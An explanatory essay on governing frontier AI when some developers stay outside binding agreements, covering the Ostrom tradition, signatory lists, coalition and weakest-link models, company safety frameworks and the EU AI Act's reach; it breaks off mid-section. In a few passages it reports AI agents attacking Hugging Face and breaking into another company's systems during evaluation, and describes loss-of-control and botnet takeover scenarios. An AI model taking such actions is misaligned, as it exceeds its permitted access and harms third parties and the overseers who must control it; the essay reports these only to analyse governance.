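# Polycentric governance of frontier AI when some developers stay outside binding agreements

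## What is polycentric governance, and who has signed what?

Polycentric governance is an arrangement in which several partly independent decision-making centres govern the same affairs and take account of one another, with none in overall charge. The term comes from the study of American cities, and scholars have since applied it to fisheries, forests and the climate. It also describes, at least roughly, how the world governs frontier AI, meaning the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The European Union and some American states have passed laws. Companies have made public promises, some at the invitation of governments and some through industry bodies. Outside groups publish their findings about the companies. No treaty or agency oversees all of this, and no single instrument covers every important developer.

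### Where the idea comes from

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren published an essay on the government of metropolitan areas, which Ostrom (1991) reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism*. A large American metropolis had many cities, counties and special districts, but no single government for the whole area. Reformers thought it had too many local governments and too little government overall, and wanted to merge them into one metropolitan authority, which critics nicknamed Gargantua.

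The three authors thought the diagnosis was premature. They define a polycentric system as having "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". In practice, the centres may act independently or depend on one another, and only evidence from each case can show which. To the extent that they take each other into account when competing, make contracts, cooperate, and use some mechanism to settle disputes, they behave predictably and can be called a system.

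The definition therefore has a structural condition, that there are many authorities, and a behavioural one, that they take account of each other. If they ignore each other, the system is fragmented rather than polycentric. In a decentralised system, a centre delegates authority that it can take back, whereas the centres in a polycentric system hold authority in their own right.

The case for having many centres of government rests largely on size, because no one size of government suits both a neighbourhood playground and a national army. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren hold that an authority's boundary should take in the events it has to control. Pasadena suffered from smog, but no city could clean its own air because the smog spread over much of southern California. County districts took on the job, and when they also proved too small, the state government took a growing part in it. The boundary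 should also take in the people whom the decisions affect. A city that discharges its sewage downstream of its own limits may give the people there no say. A single government for a whole metropolitan area, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren call Gargantua, handles airports and water supply well but small matters badly, and its residents may wait two or three years for a new sidewalk. They decline to say in advance whether one such government or many smaller ones would be better.

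They say, however, that competition among authorities does good only where the effects of each authority's choices stay inside its own boundary. Frontier safety looks much more like Pasadena's smog than its playgrounds, because the harms can cross borders. A model trained in one country soon has users in most others, and a cyberattack or epidemic prepared with its help would not stop at the border of the state that had tolerated it.

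In "Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change" (2010), Elinor Ostrom argued that households, cities, firms and states need not wait for a global climate treaty before they cut emissions. Many cuts bring local benefits such as lower fuel bills, and efforts at many scales let people find out what works and learn to trust one another. She did not claim that these efforts would together be enough, and she warned of free-riding (benefiting from others' efforts without contributing) and leakage (a restricted activity moving to places the restriction does not cover).

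The comparison with AI is weak in one respect. Each tonne of carbon that California avoids emitting does some good regardless of what others emit, but careful testing by five developers may do little good if a sixth releases a dangerous model to everybody.

### What has to hold for it to work

Scholars in this tradition think that many centres govern well only under certain conditions. Their writings suggest five, though no single text sets them out as a checklist.

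The centres need real authority. Ostrom draws on Alexander Hamilton's complaint about the American confederation of the 1780s, whose Congress passed resolutions that it could not enforce. Hamilton concluded that such a body was an organisation of states, not a government, and Ostrom puts the United Nations in the same class. By this standard, a group of companies that promise to behave well is hardly a centre. In *Polycentricity*, written a decade after the essay, Ostrom recalled that he and his two co-authors had used "political" to mean the same as "government". Later writers in the school loosened the definition to include private bodies and communities. Only the looser definition fits AI, where companies write many of the rules that they follow, but it means that some of the "centres" cannot compel anyone.

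They also need to adjust to each other. The essay's best example is Los Angeles County. From 1954, the newly incorporated city of Lakewood, and other new cities after it, bought police patrols, street sweeping and other services from the county. Each city could instead use a neighbouring city, a private contractor or its own staff, so the county had to become more responsive to keep their business. This worked because the cities were close together and could see how the others were doing, and the comparison put pressure on those that lagged behind.

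That requires monitoring, which the essay acknowledges is hard for public goods. Buyers can count units of a private good, but for a public good such as policing, a count of arrests means little until someone relates it to conditions in the town. AI safety has the same problem. Anyone can count the tests a developer ran or the pages it published, but neither number measures how likely a disaster is.

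A polycentric system also needs shared basic rules, including a shared vocabulary. Ostrom writes in the 1991 book that no one can draft a meaningful legal instrument unless people already agree on what its words mean. The system must also have some way to settle conflicts. According to the 1961 essay, its viability depends on whether it can resolve conflict and keep competition within bounds. American cities have state courts and legislatures above them, but a developer in Beijing and a developer in San Francisco have no court that both accept.

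The evidence for polycentric governance is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance* acknowledges that, sixty years after 1961, rigorous empirical studies of its causes or effects "remain few and far between", partly because it is hard to define and measure, and because its causes and effects feed back into each other. The conditions are reasonable expectations drawn from theory and cases, not established laws.

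### Three layers, and some terms

Three layers of governance affect frontier developers. Binding rules are laws or treaty duties that an authority can enforce with penalties. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on everyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU, and heavier ones on the few whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

Voluntary commitments are public promises that no authority can directly enforce. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would measure and limit the risks of their most capable models.

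The remaining layer is civil-society monitoring, in which outside organisations collect and publish evidence on what developers do. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is a small example. It records whether each of eight developers signed at Seoul, whether it published the document it promised, and how far it implemented that document. Some entries rely on the companies' own survey answers, and for others the institute could not tell how much the company had implemented.

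*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the legal distinction between hard law, which legislatures and executives make, and soft law, which covers standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. Monitoring is neither, because a monitor supplies information rather than making rules. Comparisons like Lakewood's can't begin without that information.

A frontier AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse, or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and change it by further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

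Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a crude measure of capability, but lawmakers favor it because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

A frontier safety framework, which the Seoul signatories promised, is a developer's own statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the essential feature is that the developer commits itself before a particular result has become inconvenient. Their example is a model framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, proposed in July 2025. When a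 model comes near a yellow line, the developer adds safeguards and oversight before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and the developer must stop developing or releasing a model that crosses it. One red line for biology is the point at which a model lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents.

Faveri and colleagues lean towards seeing the three layers as a collection of uncoordinated efforts rather than a polycentric system. They report that companies are unsure which principles and standards to comply with, and that those operating across borders may not know which local rules apply to them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Who Can Say No?*, writing that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that "there is no structure connecting them".

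This goes somewhat too far. Zhang and colleagues compare China, the EU, California and New York and find that they are converging on the safety framework. Since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish one and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a similar duty. Legislators have therefore adopted a form that companies developed first, which is a recognisable kind of mutual adjustment. Some connecting structures also exist. For example, the EU's AI Office chairs a taskforce that includes signatories of the Code.

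Such a structure connects only the members of one instrument. It does not cover developers that never joined or settle disputes between instruments. By the 1961 criteria, frontier AI has many centres, some adjustment among them, patchy but improving monitoring, and almost no means of settling conflicts across borders.

### Who has signed

Four lists of signatories show where the gaps lie.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, from Amazon and IBM to small European firms. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, concerns only providers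 of the most advanced models.

The UK government's official page for the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that the list of signatories was expanded once, on 7 February 2025. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, as the only Chinese frontier company among the original sixteen. The news service MLex (2025) reported that the expansion added more Chinese firms, including MiniMax.

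On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The Chinese list belongs to the China AI Industry Alliance, which institutions led by a research academy of China's industry ministry launched in 2017. New America's *Translation*, a commentary on an earlier pledge by the alliance, calls the alliance pseudo-official, so its commitments may not be "voluntary" in quite the usual sense. Seventeen companies were the first to sign the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which cover safety teams, testing before release, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research. In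 July 2025, members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a research network, launched an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It added promises to guard against the abuse of AI in high-risk settings and to cooperate internationally. Zhang and colleagues report that five new companies signed this version.

In the table, "yes" means that the company's name is on the list, as the lists stood in September 2026.

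| Developer | EU Code of Practice (2025) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) | Chinese alliance's commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta (US) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (US) | Safety and Security chapter only | Yes | Yes | No |
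| Mistral (France) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai (China) | No | Yes, as Zhipu | No | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot (China) | No | No | No | Not among the first 17; status under the 2025 text unconfirmed |

The table entry for Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is uncertain. Moonshot may be one of the five that joined in July 2025, but the published text of the 2025 framework does not list them. If it is not one of them, it is the only developer in the table with no signatures.

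The Seoul list has the most members, eight of the eleven developers, and is the only one with both American and Chinese developers, because Z.ai signed it. MiniMax and 01.AI, two smaller Chinese companies, also signed both at Seoul and with the Chinese alliance (the alliance's English text lists them under translated names that are easy to miss). The overlap between the Chinese and international promises is therefore small, and it does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

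No major Chinese developer has signed the EU Code. Among the American developers, Meta has not signed it and xAI has signed only one of its three chapters. Meta did sign at Seoul and at the White House, where the commitments are not tied to a statute as the Code is. Microsoft signed the Code but not the White House accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting there, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta's and Microsoft's opposite choices do not support a general rule that companies sign where signing demands little of them. Amazon's founder and the head of the chipmaker AMD also attended without signing, though it is not clear that anyone asked them to sign.

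A developer with "no" across its whole row may still be subject to rules. Since August 2023, as Zhang and colleagues describe, Chinese providers of generative AI services that can sway public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, regardless of what they have signed abroad. The term "non-signatory" is therefore useful only when the instrument is named. Meta, for example, has signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU Code.

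### Four ways of being outside

Developers outside an instrument got there by different routes, and the route makes a difference to what might bring them in.

Some developers refuse to sign. Meta reviewed the EU Code and rejected it within days of its publication. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code brought "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also complained that Europe's approach would hold back the development and deployment of frontier models there. When a developer gives reasons for refusing, a regulator can answer them, amend the text, or decide that they are a pretext. Such a developer usually also does business in the territory concerned, so it remains subject to the law there even if it rejects the Code.

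Partial signers accept only some of an instrument. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so according to the Commission's page, it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. How much a partial signature is worth depends on which risks a person cares about. xAI's covers the chapter that matters most to someone worried about catastrophic misuse, but leaves out the copyright commitments that matter most to an author worried about her books.

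A developer may also be outside an agreement because its state is. This is clearest with treaties, which companies cannot join. If China stayed out of a treaty on frontier AI, DeepSeek would be outside it even if its engineers wanted to join, and the people to persuade would be officials in Beijing. None of the four instruments in the table is a treaty, but the accord and the Chinese commitments are similar because each came out of one country's politics. We can't infer Mistral's attitude to safety from its absence from a list that an American president drew up with American executives. A provider from any country may sign the EU Code, so the absence of Chinese developers there looks more like a choice. However, they have given no public reasons comparable to Meta's, and it is hard to know how freely they could have signed.

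People who modify published weights are another group of non-signatories. Suppose a developer has signed everything and releases an open-weight model after careful tests. A university group trains it further on medical texts, a small company adapts it to answer customers, and somebody else strips out the safeguards and posts the result under a new name. Most such modifications are harmless. The people who made them never refused to sign, because nobody asked them. Nobody could have, since they had not yet downloaded the model when the list opened, and no one keeps a register of those who have. In the Chinese commitments, companies promise to take appropriate safety measures when they make their models open-source, but that promise applies only to the company that publishes the weights, not to those who download them. Even if a developer signs a new instrument after the release, its signature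 covers only itself, and other people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

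## How can developers outside an agreement weaken it?

A developer outside an agreement can keep doing what the members have given up, so part of the danger remains. It may also benefit so much from staying out that the members begin to question why they joined. Economists studied both problems in pollution treaties long before anyone asked about AI.

### Why the fifth developer stays out

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett uses two models to examine this. In one, the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories all depend on each other. In the other, countries repeat a game indefinitely,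 and a threatened punishment counts only if the parties would not later agree to drop it. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that there are ten identical AI developers. Each can restrain itself, say by holding back a model until its safeguards are ready. A developer that does this gives up 3.5 units of value and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the ten, itself included. If it acts alone, it ends up 2.5 units worse off, even though the ten together gain a net 6.5, so without an agreement no developer restrains itself.

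Suppose some of the developers form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group. Each act of restraint gives every member a benefit of 1 but causes the coalition a loss of 3.5. A coalition of three would not restrain itself, because it would gain only 3 from each act, but a coalition of four would gain 4 and go ahead.

| Developers restraining themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Total for all ten |
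|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

The coalition of four developers is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. A fifth developer stays out because it gets 4 outside and would get only 1.5 inside. The total payoff across all ten developers is 26, compared with 65 if they all cooperated. Each outsider gets eight times as much as a member by free-riding, and it can prefer this without being hostile or careless about safety.

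Each of the four members stays only because it expects the others to give up if it leaves. A member that expected its three partners to carry on out of conviction could leave and get a payoff of 3 instead of 0.5. In this respect, developers known to be sincere about safety are easier to exploit than those known to be calculating.

In this model, cheaper safety measures can make the outcome worse. If restraint costs 1.5 instead of 3.5, two developers are enough to make it worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks to two and the total falls to 17 out of a possible 85. If restraint costs 6.5, the stable coalition has seven members and the total is 24.5 out of 35. Large coalitions therefore form when there is least to gain from them. If the cost falls below 1, every developer restrains itself without an agreement.

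The example leaves out leakage. When a careful developer refuses a customer, the customer may go to a careless one. If half of what each member gives up moves to an outsider, the restraint of the four is worth 2 to each developer instead of 4, and each member ends up 1.5 worse off than if nobody had done anything. At that rate of leakage, a coalition would need eight members for restraint to leave its members better off. Leakage can also happen inside a company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that, after the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, an agreement that covers only releases would move some of the risky activity from the public product to the developer's own servers, where people outside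 the company can't easily see it.

Real developers also differ in how much they would lose by holding back. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Delay is expensive for a company with bills of that size. On the other hand, Barrett's pessimism is about agreements among large numbers of parties, and only about ten developers matter at the frontier. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large common stake. He also cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which nearly every country joined. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a considerably stronger reason to join.

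### When one careless developer is enough

We have assumed so far that each developer's restraint adds the same amount to everyone's safety. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that many public goods do not work this way. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. For example, a sea wall around an island protects the inhabitants only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

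Suppose restraint still lowers a developer's payoff by 3.5, but each developer now receives a benefit of 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not. If only nine restrain themselves, each of them loses 3.5, which is worse for them than the first case. The tenth gets 0, but would have got 6.5 by joining them. So if the rest restrain themselves, no developer has a reason to free-ride.

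The developers here lack assurance that the others will restrain themselves. Universal restraint is stable, but so is a state in which no developer holds back, because one that restrains itself alone loses 3.5. Each will restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a 35% chance that all the others will too. With a single rival, that rival needs to be only 35% reliable, but if there are nine and each decides independently, each has to be about 89% reliable for the combined chance to reach 35%.

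Some experimental evidence supports the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play these games in turn. As the theory predicts, they found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule. Frontier developers have less information than those players, since a developer usually learns what its rival has trained only when the rival announces it. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analysed a version in which no player knows the others' costs of contributing. Several stable outcomes are possible, and even the best is inefficient.

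The reassuring result also depends on every developer caring about the harm. Suppose one of the ten thinks the danger is mostly invented and values universal restraint at 2 instead of 10. It would have to give up 3.5 to gain 2, so it does not restrain itself, and the other nine then have no reason to either. In the additive case one sceptic would only have weakened the agreement, but here one is enough to wreck it, whatever the company's size, as long as its model is capable enough to do the damage.

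### Which AI risks are which?

The two cases differ, roughly, in whether someone who wants to cause harm can choose which developer's model to use.

Deliberate catastrophic misuse looks like a weakest-link risk. A group that wants help with a biological weapon will try one model after another, so refusals from nine models may delay it by only an afternoon if a tenth provides the help. Published weights make this worse because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Petty fraud is closer to an additive risk. Some swindlers will switch to a less restrictive model, but many will not, so each careful developer prevents some fraud regardless of what the others do. Much of the economic disruption that people fear from AI is probably additive too, since it depends on how much capability arrives in total and how fast.

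Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify, because one developer could cause a disaster alone but every developer adds to the risk. Commentators often treat it as a weakest-link risk, since a single escaped system could harm everybody. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he fears a similar but more capable swarm, which could come from any one developer, could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But while attackers can pick out the least careful developer, accidents can happen at any of them, so the chances add up. Careful developers can therefore remove a large share of the risk if the outsider is ordinary, but a much smaller share if it is reckless. If each of ten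 developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance is about 9.6%, and nine of them can bring it down to 1% by eliminating their share. If the tenth has a 20% chance instead, the same effort by the nine lowers the total only from about 27% to 20%.

Developers outside an agreement do not harm safety work that follows Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. For example, one laboratory might find a better way of training models to be honest and publish it. Outsiders can use the result too, although the theory predicts more free-riding on this kind of work than on any other.

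A careless developer is dangerous only once its models are good enough, so the weakest-link picture is also too static. If nine careful developers lead a careless tenth by a year, their care delays the danger by a year. For open-weight models, this delay is called the open-weight lag. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones, which would make the year more valuable if the developers used it for defence. But the danger is only delayed, and the nine would have to keep working to maintain the delay.

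### What happens to the lead

Gan models how long such a lead would last, using a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. In his main scenario, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. Leading developers who hold back therefore also slow outsiders somewhat, contrary to the usual account of leakage.

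He also finds that in the same scenario, with the follower still racing, a monthly ceiling on risk that binds only the leader makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when models are most capable, and lets the follower catch up at the worst time. In his results, a pause also becomes more fragile the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing while both countries hold back. A follower that secretly restarted after two years would need less than six months to reach the frozen frontier, compared with twelve at the start of the pause.

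Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Several are judgements that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied in a worked example. He also assumes that the follower learns half as much from its safety research as the leader does, which probably explains part of the finding that restraining the leader alone makes the world more dangerous. Readers who think Chinese developers are as careful as American ones have reason to give that finding less weight. The point about timing seems more reliable to me than the figures, because a rule that slows the leader just as the models become dangerous is odd under almost any assumptions.

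*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If both think losing control would be terrible enough, both pause, whatever the other does. If both fear losing the race more than losing control, and they are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Under other conditions, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. That laggard corresponds to a developer outside an agreement, and more trust would not bring it in, because it prefers to race even when it knows that the leader has stopped.

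The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. It assumes that a pause carries no risk and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Still, the preprint is right that a state acts on the danger it perceives. An outsider's opinion of the risk may matter more than anything the members offer it.

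### What the companies have written down

Two of the leading American developers have put the problem of the careless rival into their own safety documents.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, for the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If that happens, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's, though the sentence doesn't say. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision at the time.

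The clause makes most sense for a weakest-link risk. If everyone already has a rival's model that helps with a certain kind of attack, OpenAI adds little danger by dropping its own refusal to help. The argument fails for an additive risk, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent as much harm after the rival's release as before it. A strict reading of the condition about overall risk would limit the clause to weakest-link risks. But OpenAI decides whether the condition holds, and it would be deciding while a competitor was taking its customers.

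Promising to keep safeguards only as long as rivals do is a good strategy against a rival who would suffer if OpenAI relaxed its own, and a defender could say that rivals normally cooperate this way. The promise does little to restrain a rival who doesn't believe in the danger or has already published the model's weights. If several developers made such promises, one outsider's release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

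The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company was still using the existing framework, under which it placed its new model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic made a related change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This goes further than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because it applies when a rival is close behind, even if that rival has not released anything dangerous. Roussel and colleagues find the pull towards racing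 strongest when rivals are close, so the pledge no longer applies where it would have been most useful. But pausing while an equally capable and less careful rival went on might well have made nobody safer, and a pledge that a company does not expect to keep is not worth much either.

### "Pace the frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, says that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development.

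On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post titled *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). Within days, Amodei published an essay in which he asked for three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction.

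Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise these statements as an admission that none of the laboratories can slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026) similarly paraphrases Pachocki as saying that OpenAI "cannot do it alone". These paraphrases are easy to misread, because Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that "broader interventions are required", according to Rediff's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds Alarm On Unchecked AI Progress* (2026). OpenAI had just slowed down alone. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, and it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

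A laboratory can slow its own work but not that of its competitors, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, and slowing down alone puts it at a disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI described a later pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory holding back on its own can fall behind. One would expect these claims from the coalition model, but they also suit the people making them, because they give a company an excuse for not acting.

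### Does it pay to move first?

The coalition model may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out any benefit to a careful developer beyond its share of the common safety. In practice, a careful developer may also win customers who want a supplier they can trust, be ready when regulation arrives, or see its rivals copy it. In the example, a developer would restrain itself regardless of what the others did only if these private gains were worth more than 2.5 to it.

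Amodei has made the fullest case that they are worth that much, under the name "Race to the Top". He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, without figures, and he is judging his own strategy.

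Public imitation is better documented. Altman matched the promise on embedded evaluators almost at once, and safety frameworks have spread from companies to legislatures. So far, however, developers and legislatures have mostly copied testing, access and paperwork, which demand much less of developers than giving up months of progress. OpenAI's pause in August is a poor example of moving first to win trust, because it came after its own agents had broken into another company's systems. In November 2026, Amodei himself still described pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted development to go more slowly.

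He also concedes that a leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes more bluntly that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. That does not make the proposal wrong, and Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but it affects who will accept the proposal. If everybody slows down together, the leader keeps its lead and a company in third or fourth place has to stay there. The plan is even less attractive to a Chinese developer, because Amodei also wants to keep restricting the advanced chips that China can buy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Gan's model gives a reason for such restrictions, since slowing the follower's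 own research lengthens the time it needs to catch up, but they also give the follower a reason to doubt that the leader wants a partner.

An early mover may gain most from regulation. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and said that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. If a legislature adopted something similar, Anthropic would already have done much of the work needed to comply, and its rivals would have to catch up on safety. The law would also change the incentives for developers that never wanted to join an agreement. In the example of the ten developers, any penalty above 2.5 for not exercising restraint makes restraint the better choice, whatever the other nine do, provided that the authority can collect it.

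## How does binding law reach developers that signed nothing?

A penalty can change a developer's behaviour only if some authority can reach that developer. The EU's AI Act reaches developers through the European market, so it applies to a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco regardless of what that company has signed. European product law has long worked this way. A toy maker in Shenzhen that wants to sell in Lyon has to meet European safety standards whether or not it agreed to them. American state laws on frontier AI also bind developers that have signed nothing, but no Chinese model released by October 2026 had reached the training compute threshold at which they apply.

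### What puts a developer under the AI Act

The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a model, defined as anyone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge (definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

The examples of "placing on the market" in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the law firm BCLP's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, include cloud services, chatbots, access through an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model) and uploads to a public hub for direct download. Uploads matter most for open-weight developers. On this reading, DeepSeek and Moonshot become providers in Europe by posting weights on a site that Europeans can use, even if they have no office or paying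 customer there.

The threshold for a general-purpose model is low. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines one as a model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Article 53 applies to all providers of such models. They must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

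Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

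Providers of certain open-source models may be exempt from key duties in Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act if the model poses no systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* states that these providers must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy.

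It makes sense for the exemption to end where systemic risk begins. Documentation gives outsiders information about a model, and a developer that publishes the weights and architecture has already provided a good deal of it. But publication does not show whether the model can help somebody break into a power station, and it increases the danger if the model can.

A model's release date also matters, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is therefore still in its grace period, while a model the company released this autumn is not.

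### When a developer excludes Europe

A developer might try to avoid these rules with a licence that bans use of its model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, the outcome depends on who builds what.

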